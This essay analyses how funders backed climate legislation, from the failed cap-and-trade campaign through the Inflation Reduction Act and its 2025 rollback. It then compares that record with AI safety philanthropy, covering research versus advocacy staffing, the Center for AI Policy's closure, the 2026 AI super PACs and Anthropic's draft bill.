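The climate campaign's leaders mostly blamed events, and above all the president. Days after the Senate gave up on the bill, Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a USCAP member, wrote that Republican leaders had obstructed it and that Obama should have put it ahead of health reform. He advised including more businesses in the bargaining next time. Nikki Roy of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, another member, said that Obama's failure to take the lead finally killed the bill. Krupp recalled begging the White House for even a single page on what it wanted.

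Obama made clear to his advisers in his first week in office that health reform came first. In July 2009, Barbara Boxer postponed her committee's work on the climate bill, partly to make room for health reform. The bill may have lost its best chance of passing because of that delay, since the Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat six months later.

The complaint that Obama failed to lead is less convincing. Skocpol heard it in almost the same words from health reformers, whose bill passed. Joseph Aldy, who worked on energy in the White House, said that Waxman's staff and the environmental groups had asked the White House not to air its disagreements with them. Obama also lobbied hard for the House bill once the vote was close. His chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told the campaigners that they needed to find Republican supporters. Emanuel later said that they had claimed to have five but had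 none.

The campaigners' other explanation was the recession. Roy pointed out that hardly any major environmental law had passed in bad economic times. Skocpol replies that the House passed the climate bill, and both chambers passed health reform, during the same recession. She also cites a study by Brulle and two colleagues that combined many polls into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change. Concern fell steeply after mid-2007, before the recession began. Arguments between the parties had the largest effect on concern, and the economy had only a modest one.

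The recession could still help explain the climate bill's failure, because it could easily have hurt that bill while helping the health care bill. Someone afraid of losing a job has more reason than usual to want affordable health insurance, and is less willing to accept a law that might raise their electricity bill. Opponents claimed that cap-and-trade would cost a household up to $3,100 a year. Democrats disputed the figure, but it would have frightened more people in 2009 than in 2006.

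Some people involved criticized the campaign itself rather than blaming outside events. Nathan Willcox of Environment America, which took part in Clean Energy Works, said the campaign could have used more grassroots work. Chris Miller, Reid's energy adviser, said he had urged the environmental groups to build support among state officials and had wondered in the summer of 2009 where all the college students were.

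### One defeat and one comparison

Health reform passed during a recession, against richer opponents, and under a president whom its supporters also found too passive, so none of these conditions is enough on its own to defeat a major bill. It is much harder to show that HCAN made the difference, because the health and climate bills differed in so many other ways.

Comparing districts would be a better test. If Democrats in districts where HCAN was active held firm more often than similar Democrats elsewhere, that would be good evidence for organising. But HCAN set out to work in almost every Democratic district, so there were few left to compare. A funder who wants to learn whether organising works could fund it in only some of a group of similar districts, though few would risk this during a close fight in Congress.

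Skocpol's criticism of USCAP's judgement does not depend on the health comparison. The coalition assumed that big companies could deliver Republican votes, and the League of Conservation Voters' scores gave strong grounds for doubting it. McCain, in whom the campaigners had placed so much hope, scored even lower than his party's leaders in Congress in 2007, 2008 and 2009. The campaigners could have looked this up before they published their blueprint. The funders deserve the same criticism, since they could have asked each year which senators were likely to supply the missing votes.

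The case for organising rests on a much narrower result. The House gave final approval to the health bill by 219 votes to 212, the same margin by which it had passed the climate bill nine months earlier. If four members had switched sides, Skocpol would have had two defeats to compare, and HCAN would have been remembered as an expensive failure even if it had done nothing differently. In NCRP's *Philanthropy and Organizing*, one of HCAN's funders recalls learning only after the law was safe how nervous the foundation's board had been. The funder was not sure that the board would have paid for any more organising if HCAN had lost.

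## Policy durability: what climate funders changed after 2010, and what lasted

A policy is durable if it survives a change of government. US health reform, for example, passed narrowly in 2010 and is still law. Durability is separate from whether a law passes or how much it cuts emissions. A weak law can last for decades and change little. A strong law can be repealed or expire within a few years, but it may still have lasting effects, since a wind farm built with its subsidies keeps running after the subsidies end.

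Durability changes what a campaign is worth. The earlier example of a $100 billion climate law assumed that the law would last. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of surviving the next change of government, and prevents only $20 billion of damage if it doesn't. A campaign that adds five points to its chance of passing is then worth

5% × (50% × $100 billion + 50% × $20 billion) = $3 billion,

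down from $5 billion. Once the law has passed, adding five points to its chance of survival is worth

5% × ($100 billion − $20 billion) = $4 billion.

On these figures, a funder should pay more to defend the law than to improve its chance of passing by the same amount.

Critics of the cap-and-trade campaign focused mostly on how to win the next law. They told funders to organise outside Washington and back a wider range of groups and technologies. Funders took some of this advice, so the years after 2010 are a partial test of it.

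### Where the money went

Nisbet classified 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, by their main purpose. They were made by 19 foundations for American climate and energy work between 2011 and 2015. Eight of the foundations belonged to the *Design to Win* group, and three were other large environmental funders, including MacArthur. The remaining eight, such as Michael Bloomberg's foundation, which fought coal, each had a distinctive approach.

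| Purpose of the grants, 2011–2015 | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and public mobilisation | 151.5 | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | 91.4 | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12% |
| Cleaner transport | 21.0 | 4% |
| Cleaner gas, carbon capture and other low-carbon technology | 10.5 | 2% |

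Funding for carbon pricing had almost vanished. Grants to promote a carbon tax or cap-and-trade totaled about $740,000 over the five years, whereas grants that mentioned a cap or trading had totaled $39.6 million in 2008–2010. Some funders instead gave $5.4 million to promote and defend the EPA's limits on power plant emissions. Such rules don't need a vote in Congress, but a new president can start replacing them, as Donald Trump did in 2017.

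More money also went to states, cities and poorer communities. The foundations spent $18.7 million on carbon-neutral cities and greener regional economies, $17.3 million on local adaptation and $16.2 million on fairness for low-income and minority communities. Another $25.2 million helped bring energy-saving renovations and renewable power to affordable housing. Still, two-thirds of all the money went to national work.

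Grants for mobilising the public on all topics, including climate and fracking, came to about $43 million, or 8% of the total. Hardly any critics who wanted grassroots organising would have been satisfied with how funders spent it, because about $18 million of the $23.3 million for mobilisation on climate change went to the Nature Conservancy and to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the big environmental groups. Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of all the money, but the $230.4 million he lists for them is 41% of the total.

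The figures also overstate how much the original climate funders changed, because Nisbet's later count included more foundations. His earlier count covered only the *Design to Win* group, while 39% of the money in the later one came from foundations outside it. Two of these, Bloomberg's and MacArthur, gave $35 million of the $42 million spent against coal. His records also cover only two of the five years each for ClimateWorks and Bloomberg.

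Funders' technology preferences hardly changed. None of the 2,502 grants promoted nuclear power, and $175,000 went to opposing it. Carbon capture received $1.3 million. Nisbet thought this was a mistake because several expert projections relied on both technologies. He also argued in Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* that members of Congress from both parties find it easiest to work together on these subjects.

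### Movement building and outreach to conservatives

Funders who thought the climate cause needed more public support looked for it in different places. Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that climate action would come only if a progressive coalition won elections. By Nisbet's account, he spent about $150 million mobilising climate voters for Democrats. The Chorus Foundation promised ten years of support to groups seeking a fair transition away from fossil fuels in places such as eastern Kentucky and Buffalo. The Schmidt Family Foundation backed the groups that led the campaign for a fracking ban in New York State.

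Hewlett's Jonathan Pershing pointed out that every major American environmental law had passed with votes from both parties. MacArthur paid for EDF and the Nature Conservancy to approach Republicans in the states. It also supported the educational arm of Citizens' Climate Lobby, which held nearly 1,400 meetings with members of Congress in 2017 and brought about a House climate caucus of 31 Republicans and 31 Democrats.

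Marc Gunther's charge that the two approaches undermined each other is plausible but hard to test. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, told him that the fights over fracking and the Keystone XL oil pipeline had polarised the debate, and that this was partly deliberate. Nisbet thinks these fights probably gave Republican donors and activists something to rally voters against. Neither Nordhaus nor Nisbet measured the effect, and Republicans in Congress had turned against environmental measures long before the pipeline protests.

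The foundations' own grants were probably too small to have much effect either way. Nisbet counted $155,000 in grants specifically to oppose oil and gas pipelines and exports, and about $2 million to engage conservatives. Some general grants may also have funded these efforts, and Steyer's election spending was far larger than either amount.

### Beyond Coal and cheap gas

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign worked with local groups to shut coal plants one at a time, often by going to court, and did not depend on Congress. The club received $48.9 million for all its climate and energy work, the most of any recipient in Nisbet's data. By 2017, Bloomberg had committed $80 million to the campaign, and the club claimed to have helped close 262 plants since 2010, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

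Bloomberg's money works out to about $305,000 per plant closed. But fracking made natural gas much cheaper over the same years, so older coal plants were losing money whether or not anyone sued them. If cheap gas would have closed nine in ten of the 262 plants anyway, the campaign closed about 26, at a cost of roughly $3 million each.

That could still be a good buy. If each of the 26 plants emitted a million tons of carbon dioxide a year, gas replaced the power at half the emissions, and the campaign brought each closure forward by only two years, it would have saved a million tons per plant, at about $3 a ton. Nobody knows what share of the closures the campaign caused, and there may be no true share, because some closures may have needed both the campaign and cheap gas. A lawsuit that forces a utility to buy pollution controls is more likely to close a plant when gas offers a cheap alternative.

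Natural gas also divided environmental groups. EDF worked with gas companies to reduce leaks and pollution, while the Sierra Club, whose coal campaign benefited from cheap gas, fought drilling in several states. Foundations in Nisbet's study gave $6.8 million to restrict or ban fracking and $8.3 million to make gas cleaner and safer. This is a clearer example of funders working against each other than the dispute over how to treat Republicans.

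The closures are more durable than federal rules. *Design to Win* warned of lock-in from new coal plants, but closures are also hard to reverse. Once a utility has demolished a plant and built something else, a new president cannot bring it back by repealing a rule.

### How the Inflation Reduction Act passed

When Congress returned to climate legislation in 2021, Democrats proposed subsidies instead of a carbon price. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which became law in August 2022, offered tax credits to companies that built wind and solar farms or made batteries, and to people who bought electric cars.

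Subsidies avoided the regional split that had hurt cap-and-trade, because taxpayers everywhere share the cost of a tax credit. The companies that receive the credit also have a reason to support the law. But the government could not be sure how much the subsidies would cost. When the Inflation Reduction Act passed, the usual estimate of its energy and climate spending was $369 billion over ten years. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Acts clean energy* (2025), an Oxford policy brief, cites later estimates of up to $730 billion from the Congressional Budget Office and up to $1.2 trillion from Goldman Sachs.

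Democrats used reconciliation, the budget procedure that the cap-and-trade campaigners had talked Harry Reid out of using. It let them pass the bill without Republican votes, but they had only 50 senators, so any Democratic senator could block it. Joe Manchin of West Virginia was the hardest to win over. He had once fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a campaign advertisement.

Activists, many from the youth-led Sunrise Movement, protested against Senator Manchin for months, paddling kayaks up to his houseboat and surrounding his car. The talks seemed to collapse for good in July 2022, but Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, then negotiated a bill in private. Their bill, which came with a side deal favouring more drilling, passed the Senate by a single vote.

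*What Was Philanthropy’s Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill*, an article from the month the IRA became law, credits foundations with helping in several ways:

- **Lobbying.** The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups with money from Hewlett, MacArthur and others, used its long relationship with Manchin. The National Wildlife Federation reportedly sent economists to persuade him that the bill would help with inflation.
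- **Protest.** Packard and the Open Society Foundations had each given Sunrise more than $1 million. Foundation money went to its 501(c)(3) arm, which it kept separate from its political work.
- **Research.** The Sloan Foundation supported a Tufts University study of federal green banks and loan guarantees, both of which ended up in the bill.

The evidence for all this is thin. The article relies on press reports and on people who worked for the bill, several of whom claimed little credit. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who led the Tufts work, said of her policy briefs, "I have no idea if they were influential or not." Bill Gates, who had courted Manchin for years, said he didn't want to take credit. The protests may not have helped, since a senator from a conservative coal state might gain at home by standing up to left-wing protesters. The argument that they did help is that it is hard to imagine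 they had no effect.

Activists probably had more influence earlier. Nisbet concluded in 2018 that climate advocates and their funders had clearly strengthened the Democratic Party's commitment to climate policy. That commitment kept climate policy on the agenda through 18 months of failed talks. Hahrie Han, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins whose work Hewlett has funded, thinks the IRA shows the value of running inside and outside campaigns together.

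The IRA is weaker support for Skocpol's advice than it first appears. It passed in 2022, when the movement was larger. But the policy had also changed from a charge on carbon to a subsidy for clean energy, and it needed only 50 Senate votes instead of 60. Either change might have been enough without a larger movement.

### What the next government undid

Pershing was wrong that a bill needed votes from both parties to pass, since the Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes. However, the law stayed intact for less than three years.

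In July 2025, Trump, back in office with a Republican Congress, signed a budget law that cut much of the IRA. According to *How the Inflation Reduction Act Died in the U.S. Congress*, the main changes were to phase out tax credits for wind and solar projects not in service by the end of 2027 and to end the credits for electric cars and home solar panels. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton, estimated that the IRA would have brought American emissions more than 40% below their 2005 level by 2035. With the cuts, he expects a reduction of about 25%. Cheap gas and cheaper solar panels would have produced some of that reduction even without the IRA.

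The EPA's powers were cut next. In 2009 the agency had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding underpins nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act, according to *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (Daly, 2026). On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew it and scrapped all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the repeal covers only the finding for new vehicles and engines, so the power plant standards would have to be repealed separately.

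In *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, Chemnick (2026) reported in August that this second repeal had been stuck in White House review since May, and suggested that the delay might be deliberate. The Justice Department was about to tell the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, rather than states and cities, the main regulator of greenhouse gases, while the EPA was justifying the withdrawal of its rules by saying that the Act doesn't give it that role.

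The courts have not settled the vehicle repeal either. The first challenge came within a week, and about 20 states, several large cities and groups including EDF and the Sierra Club are now involved. In July 2026 they asked the federal appeals court in Washington to pause the case, arguing that the EPA had introduced new analysis that nobody had been able to check. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Menton (2026), who also supports the repeal, suspects in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that the court may be stalling until a Democratic president can reverse the repeal in 2029. Delay helps the challengers in this way whatever the court intends, but the vehicle standards are gone in the meantime.

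Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. McDermott (2026) explains in *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills* that they can hold hearings and bargain over spending but lack the votes to override a veto. Abrahams (2026), writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in *What Do the Results of the Midterm Elections Mean for Clean Energy*, thinks the new Congress is unlikely to reverse the federal rollbacks.

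### Why benefits to Republican districts were not enough

The IRA's designers hoped that factories and jobs would make the law durable by creating groups of people who would defend it, according to *breaking down or charging up*, a University of Pennsylvania study of the law's local political effects. Much of the money went to places whose representatives had voted against the law. In one count of 210 large manufacturing projects, in Inside Climate News' *Foes of Biden’s Climate Plan Sought a ‘New Solyndra’*, Republican districts had 72% of the 74,181 new jobs and 86% of the $86.3 billion in private investment.

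Leah Stokes, a political scientist, thought corporate investment and lobbying would help save the main clean energy credits, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans weigh clean energy incentives as political winds shift*. Support for the credits was growing among House Republicans in March 2025, four months before most of them voted for the cuts.

The plan failed partly because factories take years to build, and many of the IRA's were still at an early stage when Trump took office. A town loses less when a planned factory is canceled than when one that already employs its residents closes.

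The politicians who passed the law also got little credit for it. In a 2026 study described in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley found that voters were more likely to credit their governor than President Biden, even if they had noticed new clean energy projects nearby. Half of Republicans thought such projects were good for the local economy, but this did not protect the law, perhaps because few people would change their vote over it.

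For Republican members of Congress, the risk of losing their party's nomination was more pressing than the loss of clean energy spending in their districts. *Clean energy spending boosts GOP districts*, a news report from before the vote, describes members who would not break with Trump even though their districts benefited. The bill that cut the clean energy credits also extended large tax cuts, so saving the credits could mean voting against the president's whole programme. Senator Bob Bennett had lost the Republican nomination in 2010 over a smaller break with his party.

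The Senate nonetheless passed the bill by only 51 to 50, so one more Republican vote against it would have blocked that version. The plan came closer to working than the outcome suggests, although Republican leaders might have won another vote by offering concessions. The plan may also have softened the cuts, since the repeal was only partial.

Bipartisan support seems to have protected some parts of the law. The credits for nuclear power and carbon capture, which many Republicans liked, survived largely intact. Nisbet had criticised foundations for neglecting both technologies. Powerful companies also backed the two credits, including oil producers for carbon capture, so party support was not their only protection.

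There is little sign that outside pressure protected the rest. The protest movement had formed to demand a law, but some of its groups, including the Climate Justice Alliance and the Indigenous Environmental Network, had denounced the IRA for its compromises. It is also hard to organise marches in support of tax credits for manufacturers.

The Affordable Care Act is again the useful comparison, one already drawn in *How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path*, a Georgetown law article. The health law also passed without Republican votes, yet it survived when a Republican Congress tried to repeal it in 2017. By then it was seven years old, and millions of people had insurance they would have lost. The IRA was less than three years old when it faced a similar repeal effort. A funder who wants the next climate law to last might therefore pay for routine work in its first two years,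 such as helping projects get permits, so that more of them are running by the next election.

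## Research, insider work and public advocacy in AI safety funding

Congress has yet to pass a major AI safety law, so AI safety funders have nothing like the Inflation Reduction Act to defend. Their critics say that they have paid hardly anyone to get such a law passed, and that most of the money goes to research on what governments should do.

Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), has made this complaint at the greatest length. CAIP was a small group that lobbied Congress. In 2025 he published seven essays, which he summarises in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. By then most of the large AI safety funders had turned CAIP down, and it was about to close. He had an obvious interest in the argument, but he also had more experience than most people of how these funders treat advocates.

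### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's best-known estimate covers people in the United States who work on AI governance, meaning the rules for AI rather than the technology. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted staff by job title. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts went in one column, and people in government relations, communications and similar jobs went in the other. He split managers and support staff between the two. He ended up with the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates:

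202.5 ÷ 55.75 = about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

Green-Lowe usually rounds this ratio down to three to one. He has not published the list of names, partly because some groups prefer not to advertise that they work on catastrophic risk. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, while adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he also left out, would raise it to about 4. Job titles show only roughly what people do, since a researcher may spend part of the year briefing officials. Green-Lowe tried allowing for this and still got nearly three to one.

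Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards. He argues that research on AI rules does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. A building site with only two workers can't spare one as a full-time surveyor, though a site with a thousand can. This is a fair point, but funders can't work out the right ratio from it, and research can become useful years later. The health reformers of 2009 relied on policy studies that a foundation had been funding since the 1990s. Green-Lowe replies that AI policy already has enough ideas, and lists eleven proposals that researchers have published but nobody has drafted in detail or promoted in Congress.

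Green-Lowe also looked at the staff who choose the grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a smaller funder, Macroscopic Ventures. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy. He counted five close calls as half an expert each, and ten people with minor experience as 15% of an expert each. That comes to about five experts, against the equivalent of 19 people with academic-style research backgrounds, or nearly four researchers per advocate. The weights are guesses, and leaving out the ten people with minor experience would raise the ratio to about five to one. Green-Lowe concludes that researchers prefer to fund researchers. But a funder that had already decided to support research would also hire people who understand it.

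A former colleague of his at CAIP estimated that direct advocacy, mostly by 501(c)(4) groups, accounted for less than 2% of the grants that funders had made public. Allowing for unpublished grants, the colleague raised the estimate to under 3%, or around $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year. The colleague's 90% confidence interval was 1% to 15%, or $8 million to $120 million of the same total.

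Other writers have since repeated these figures with fewer caveats. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from 2026, cites the ratio of 3.6. It also offers some evidence that the field's message is not getting through: of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only one mentioned "takeover". Another essay, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A reader named five more, each over $1 million. The author admitted having searched for the word "policy", but replied that all five seemed to have gone to 501(c)(3)s, which can do little lobbying.

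### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP wanted Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI systems, with independent auditors to evaluate them. It wrote a model bill to do this, and more modest proposals on cybersecurity, whistleblower protection and planning for the most advanced AI models. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills.

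Green-Lowe put the cost to donors at about $2 million, which is roughly $5,000 a meeting. The value of that spending depends on whether any of the meetings made a useful law more likely, and the former colleague who wrote an account of the closure says nobody really knows.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had funded CAIP more than once. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic all declined to fund it, and CAIP stopped work in 2025 when its money ran out.

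CAIP caused some of its own trouble. It hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early, including a co-founder who left within a year of starting the organisation. Green-Lowe suspects that funders read too much into that departure. The colleague began writing believing that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to CAIP's failings after people who knew the funders said the problem was mostly CAIP.

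The closure is therefore weak evidence of a general bias. Other advocacy groups raised money in the same period. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

### Why funders hold back

Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, because grants to them are sensitive and get worse tax treatment, so few donors will fund them.

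Funders also worry that a clumsy advocacy campaign can turn one party against the cause, which is worse than wasting money on a research paper that nobody reads. The climate record gives them reason to worry, since the gap between the parties on environmental votes grew for 20 years before cap-and-trade failed. CAIP's former staff answer that AI was going to become a political issue anyway, and that careful advocates who work with both parties may make it less partisan.

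A campaign might also win a weak law that then stays in place for decades. The colleague points out that Congress repeals less than one law per session on average, and suggests that advocates write expiry dates into their bills. The IRA's credits for carbon capture survived while those for electric cars did not, which suggests that this danger is greatest for laws that powerful companies like.

Finally, a poor advocate may take up officials' time that a better one needed. CAIP's former staff think this worry is exaggerated, since a good meeting can leave an official more interested in the subject. But Green-Lowe himself estimated in 2025 that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he was right, one bad meeting could use up all of that time.

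One Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the quality of advocacy matters more than the kind. The grantmaker was excited about people with experience in Congress meeting staffers and about good writers building an audience, but was very nervous about groups that win quick victories with bad arguments. This is a reason to choose advocates carefully, but it would justify a small advocacy budget only if good advocates are scarce.

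Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, agrees with much of the critics' diagnosis. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he calls a lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk, and wants people who expect disaster to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he thinks most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples include government AI safety institutes, the European Union's code of practice for AI companies and American export controls on advanced chips.

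Muehlhauser also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. This is in tension with the fear of partisanship, because a funder who wants support from both parties needs conservative allies. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work but that there were too few good projects. Another commenter replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting them.

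Coefficient Giving's own documents show a similar preference for research and quiet persuasion. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, named six subject areas, none of which was advocacy. One was policy development, which means working out proposals in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out. Coefficient Giving was therefore offering to pay for the drafting that Green-Lowe says is missing, but not for lobbyists to promote the draft.

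In July 2026, Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to take over its American AI policy grants. According to its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he is recruiting "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers. He wants philanthropy to ensure that good ideas are ready to use and that there are "thoughtful people in the room". His appointment partly addresses Green-Lowe's complaint that grantmakers lack policy experience, but the announcement does not mention organising voters.

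### A different complaint from Skocpol's

Green-Lowe's complaint differs from Theda Skocpol's. The climate funders Skocpol criticised had spent heavily on lobbying and too little on organising, while Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders have neglected both. CAIP's 406 meetings were insider work of the kind Skocpol thought could not pass a law without organised supporters behind it.

| Kind of work | In the cap-and-trade campaign | In AI safety |
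|---|---|---|
| Research | The Bipartisan Policy Center's studies | Policy papers from think tanks |
| Insider work | USCAP's negotiations over permits | CAIP's meetings with congressional staff |
| Outside pressure | 1Sky's volunteers in 29 states | PauseAI US's local groups, Humans First's town halls |

PauseAI US, which has more than 15 local groups, wants a treaty against building the most advanced systems. Humans First, a conservative group, held town halls in ten cities. Some grants fit none of the three rows. For example, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism will spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Good reporting may change what voters think, but the funder does not choose the message.

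Muehlhauser's examples make a good case for insider work, but hardly any of them needed a vote in Congress, and other officials can reverse decisions made without one. The Trump administration loosened the chip export controls in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.95 million on lobbying that year, seven times as much as the year before. That October, the Senate passed a defence bill that included a measure requiring chipmakers to serve American customers first, but the House and Senate left the measure out of the final text.

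*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* compares the $310,000 that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from the industry. The larger figure is the total for 11 big technology companies, which also lobby on many other issues. Treating it all as AI lobbying is the same kind of mistake that both sides made in the climate dispute. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the AI safety group. The gap with the whole industry is far larger but hard to measure.

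The essay asks individual donors to fill the gap because foundations mostly can't. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) cannot deduct the first $25,000 under the rules for 2026, and saves 35% in federal tax on the rest:

$1,000,000 − 35% × $975,000 = $658,750.

For the same personal cost, this donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). To match a gift to a 501(c)(3), each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) must therefore do about one and a half times as much good. That is a modest requirement if advocacy is as neglected as Green-Lowe says.

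### The money in the 2026 elections

Advocates had far more money in 2026 than at the time of Green-Lowe's count, and much of it went into elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. The super PAC Leading the Future aimed to discourage AI regulation. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

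The threat brought in new donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began giving because he did not want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). The largest safety network is built around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that backs candidates in both parties. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios (2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). That included $20 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

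That makes at least $100 million for a single group, or five times what CAIP's former colleague thought all AI safety advocacy received in a year. The figure of under 3% is therefore badly out of date. But the publicly named donors are mostly an AI company, technology workers, unions and rich individuals, not the foundations that Green-Lowe criticised.

Anthropic (2026) says that its gifts pay for education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. But money for a group's policy work can free other donations for campaigns, so the restriction is weaker than it seems. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action for passing money to three super PACs without naming its donors. Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it routed more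 than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke the rules.

Two newer groups set out to punish candidates close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance is funded by AI company employees and by unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) calls these groups populists because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. By her count, safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, and industry committees $27.9 million. Leading the Future's donors had begun to reconsider, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

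| Group | Record in the races Gage lists |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost the three competitive general-election races it picked |
| Public First network | All four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and nearly all the candidates whom the populists opposed were Republicans. Public First's network supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. The simplest explanation is that voters were choosing between parties. The Democratic gains cannot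 explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, but that is only one race.

A primary is a better test of the effect of money, because the candidates belong to the same party. The primary these groups spent the most on was the Democratic one for a House seat in New York, where Alex Bores, the author of a state AI bill, was running. The two main networks spent $21.3 million on it. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that against Bores, and the other $13 million or so presumably came from his supporters. He lost in June. Leading the Future also gained little from its spending, because the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

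Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 US midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters gave that weight to other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

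The ballot measures are the clearest case of outside pressure. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local votes across ten states. These voters are the organised constituents Skocpol wanted, and they come from both parties. But many of them are worried about a building near their homes, so they may not campaign for safety tests on AI models. The super PACs can also punish politicians, but they do it mostly with advertisements, which leave no local organisation behind after the election.

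The funders' fear of partisanship looks more reasonable after 2026 than it did when CAIP closed. Public First supported both parties, but most of its winning candidates were Democrats. Guardrails wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, though some Democrats have complained that it also opposes members of their party. But foundations had little to do with any of this, which supports CAIP's argument that AI would become a party issue whether or not they got involved.

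### Anthropic's draft bill

USCAP has no exact counterpart in AI policy. The closest is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the main terms. Outside evaluators would check AI models but would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

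Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. A court test that requires imminent catastrophe is hard to meet, since the evidence may not exist until the harm has begun. If evaluators need no licence, companies may also be able to pick lenient ones. Anthropic said that the proposal's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

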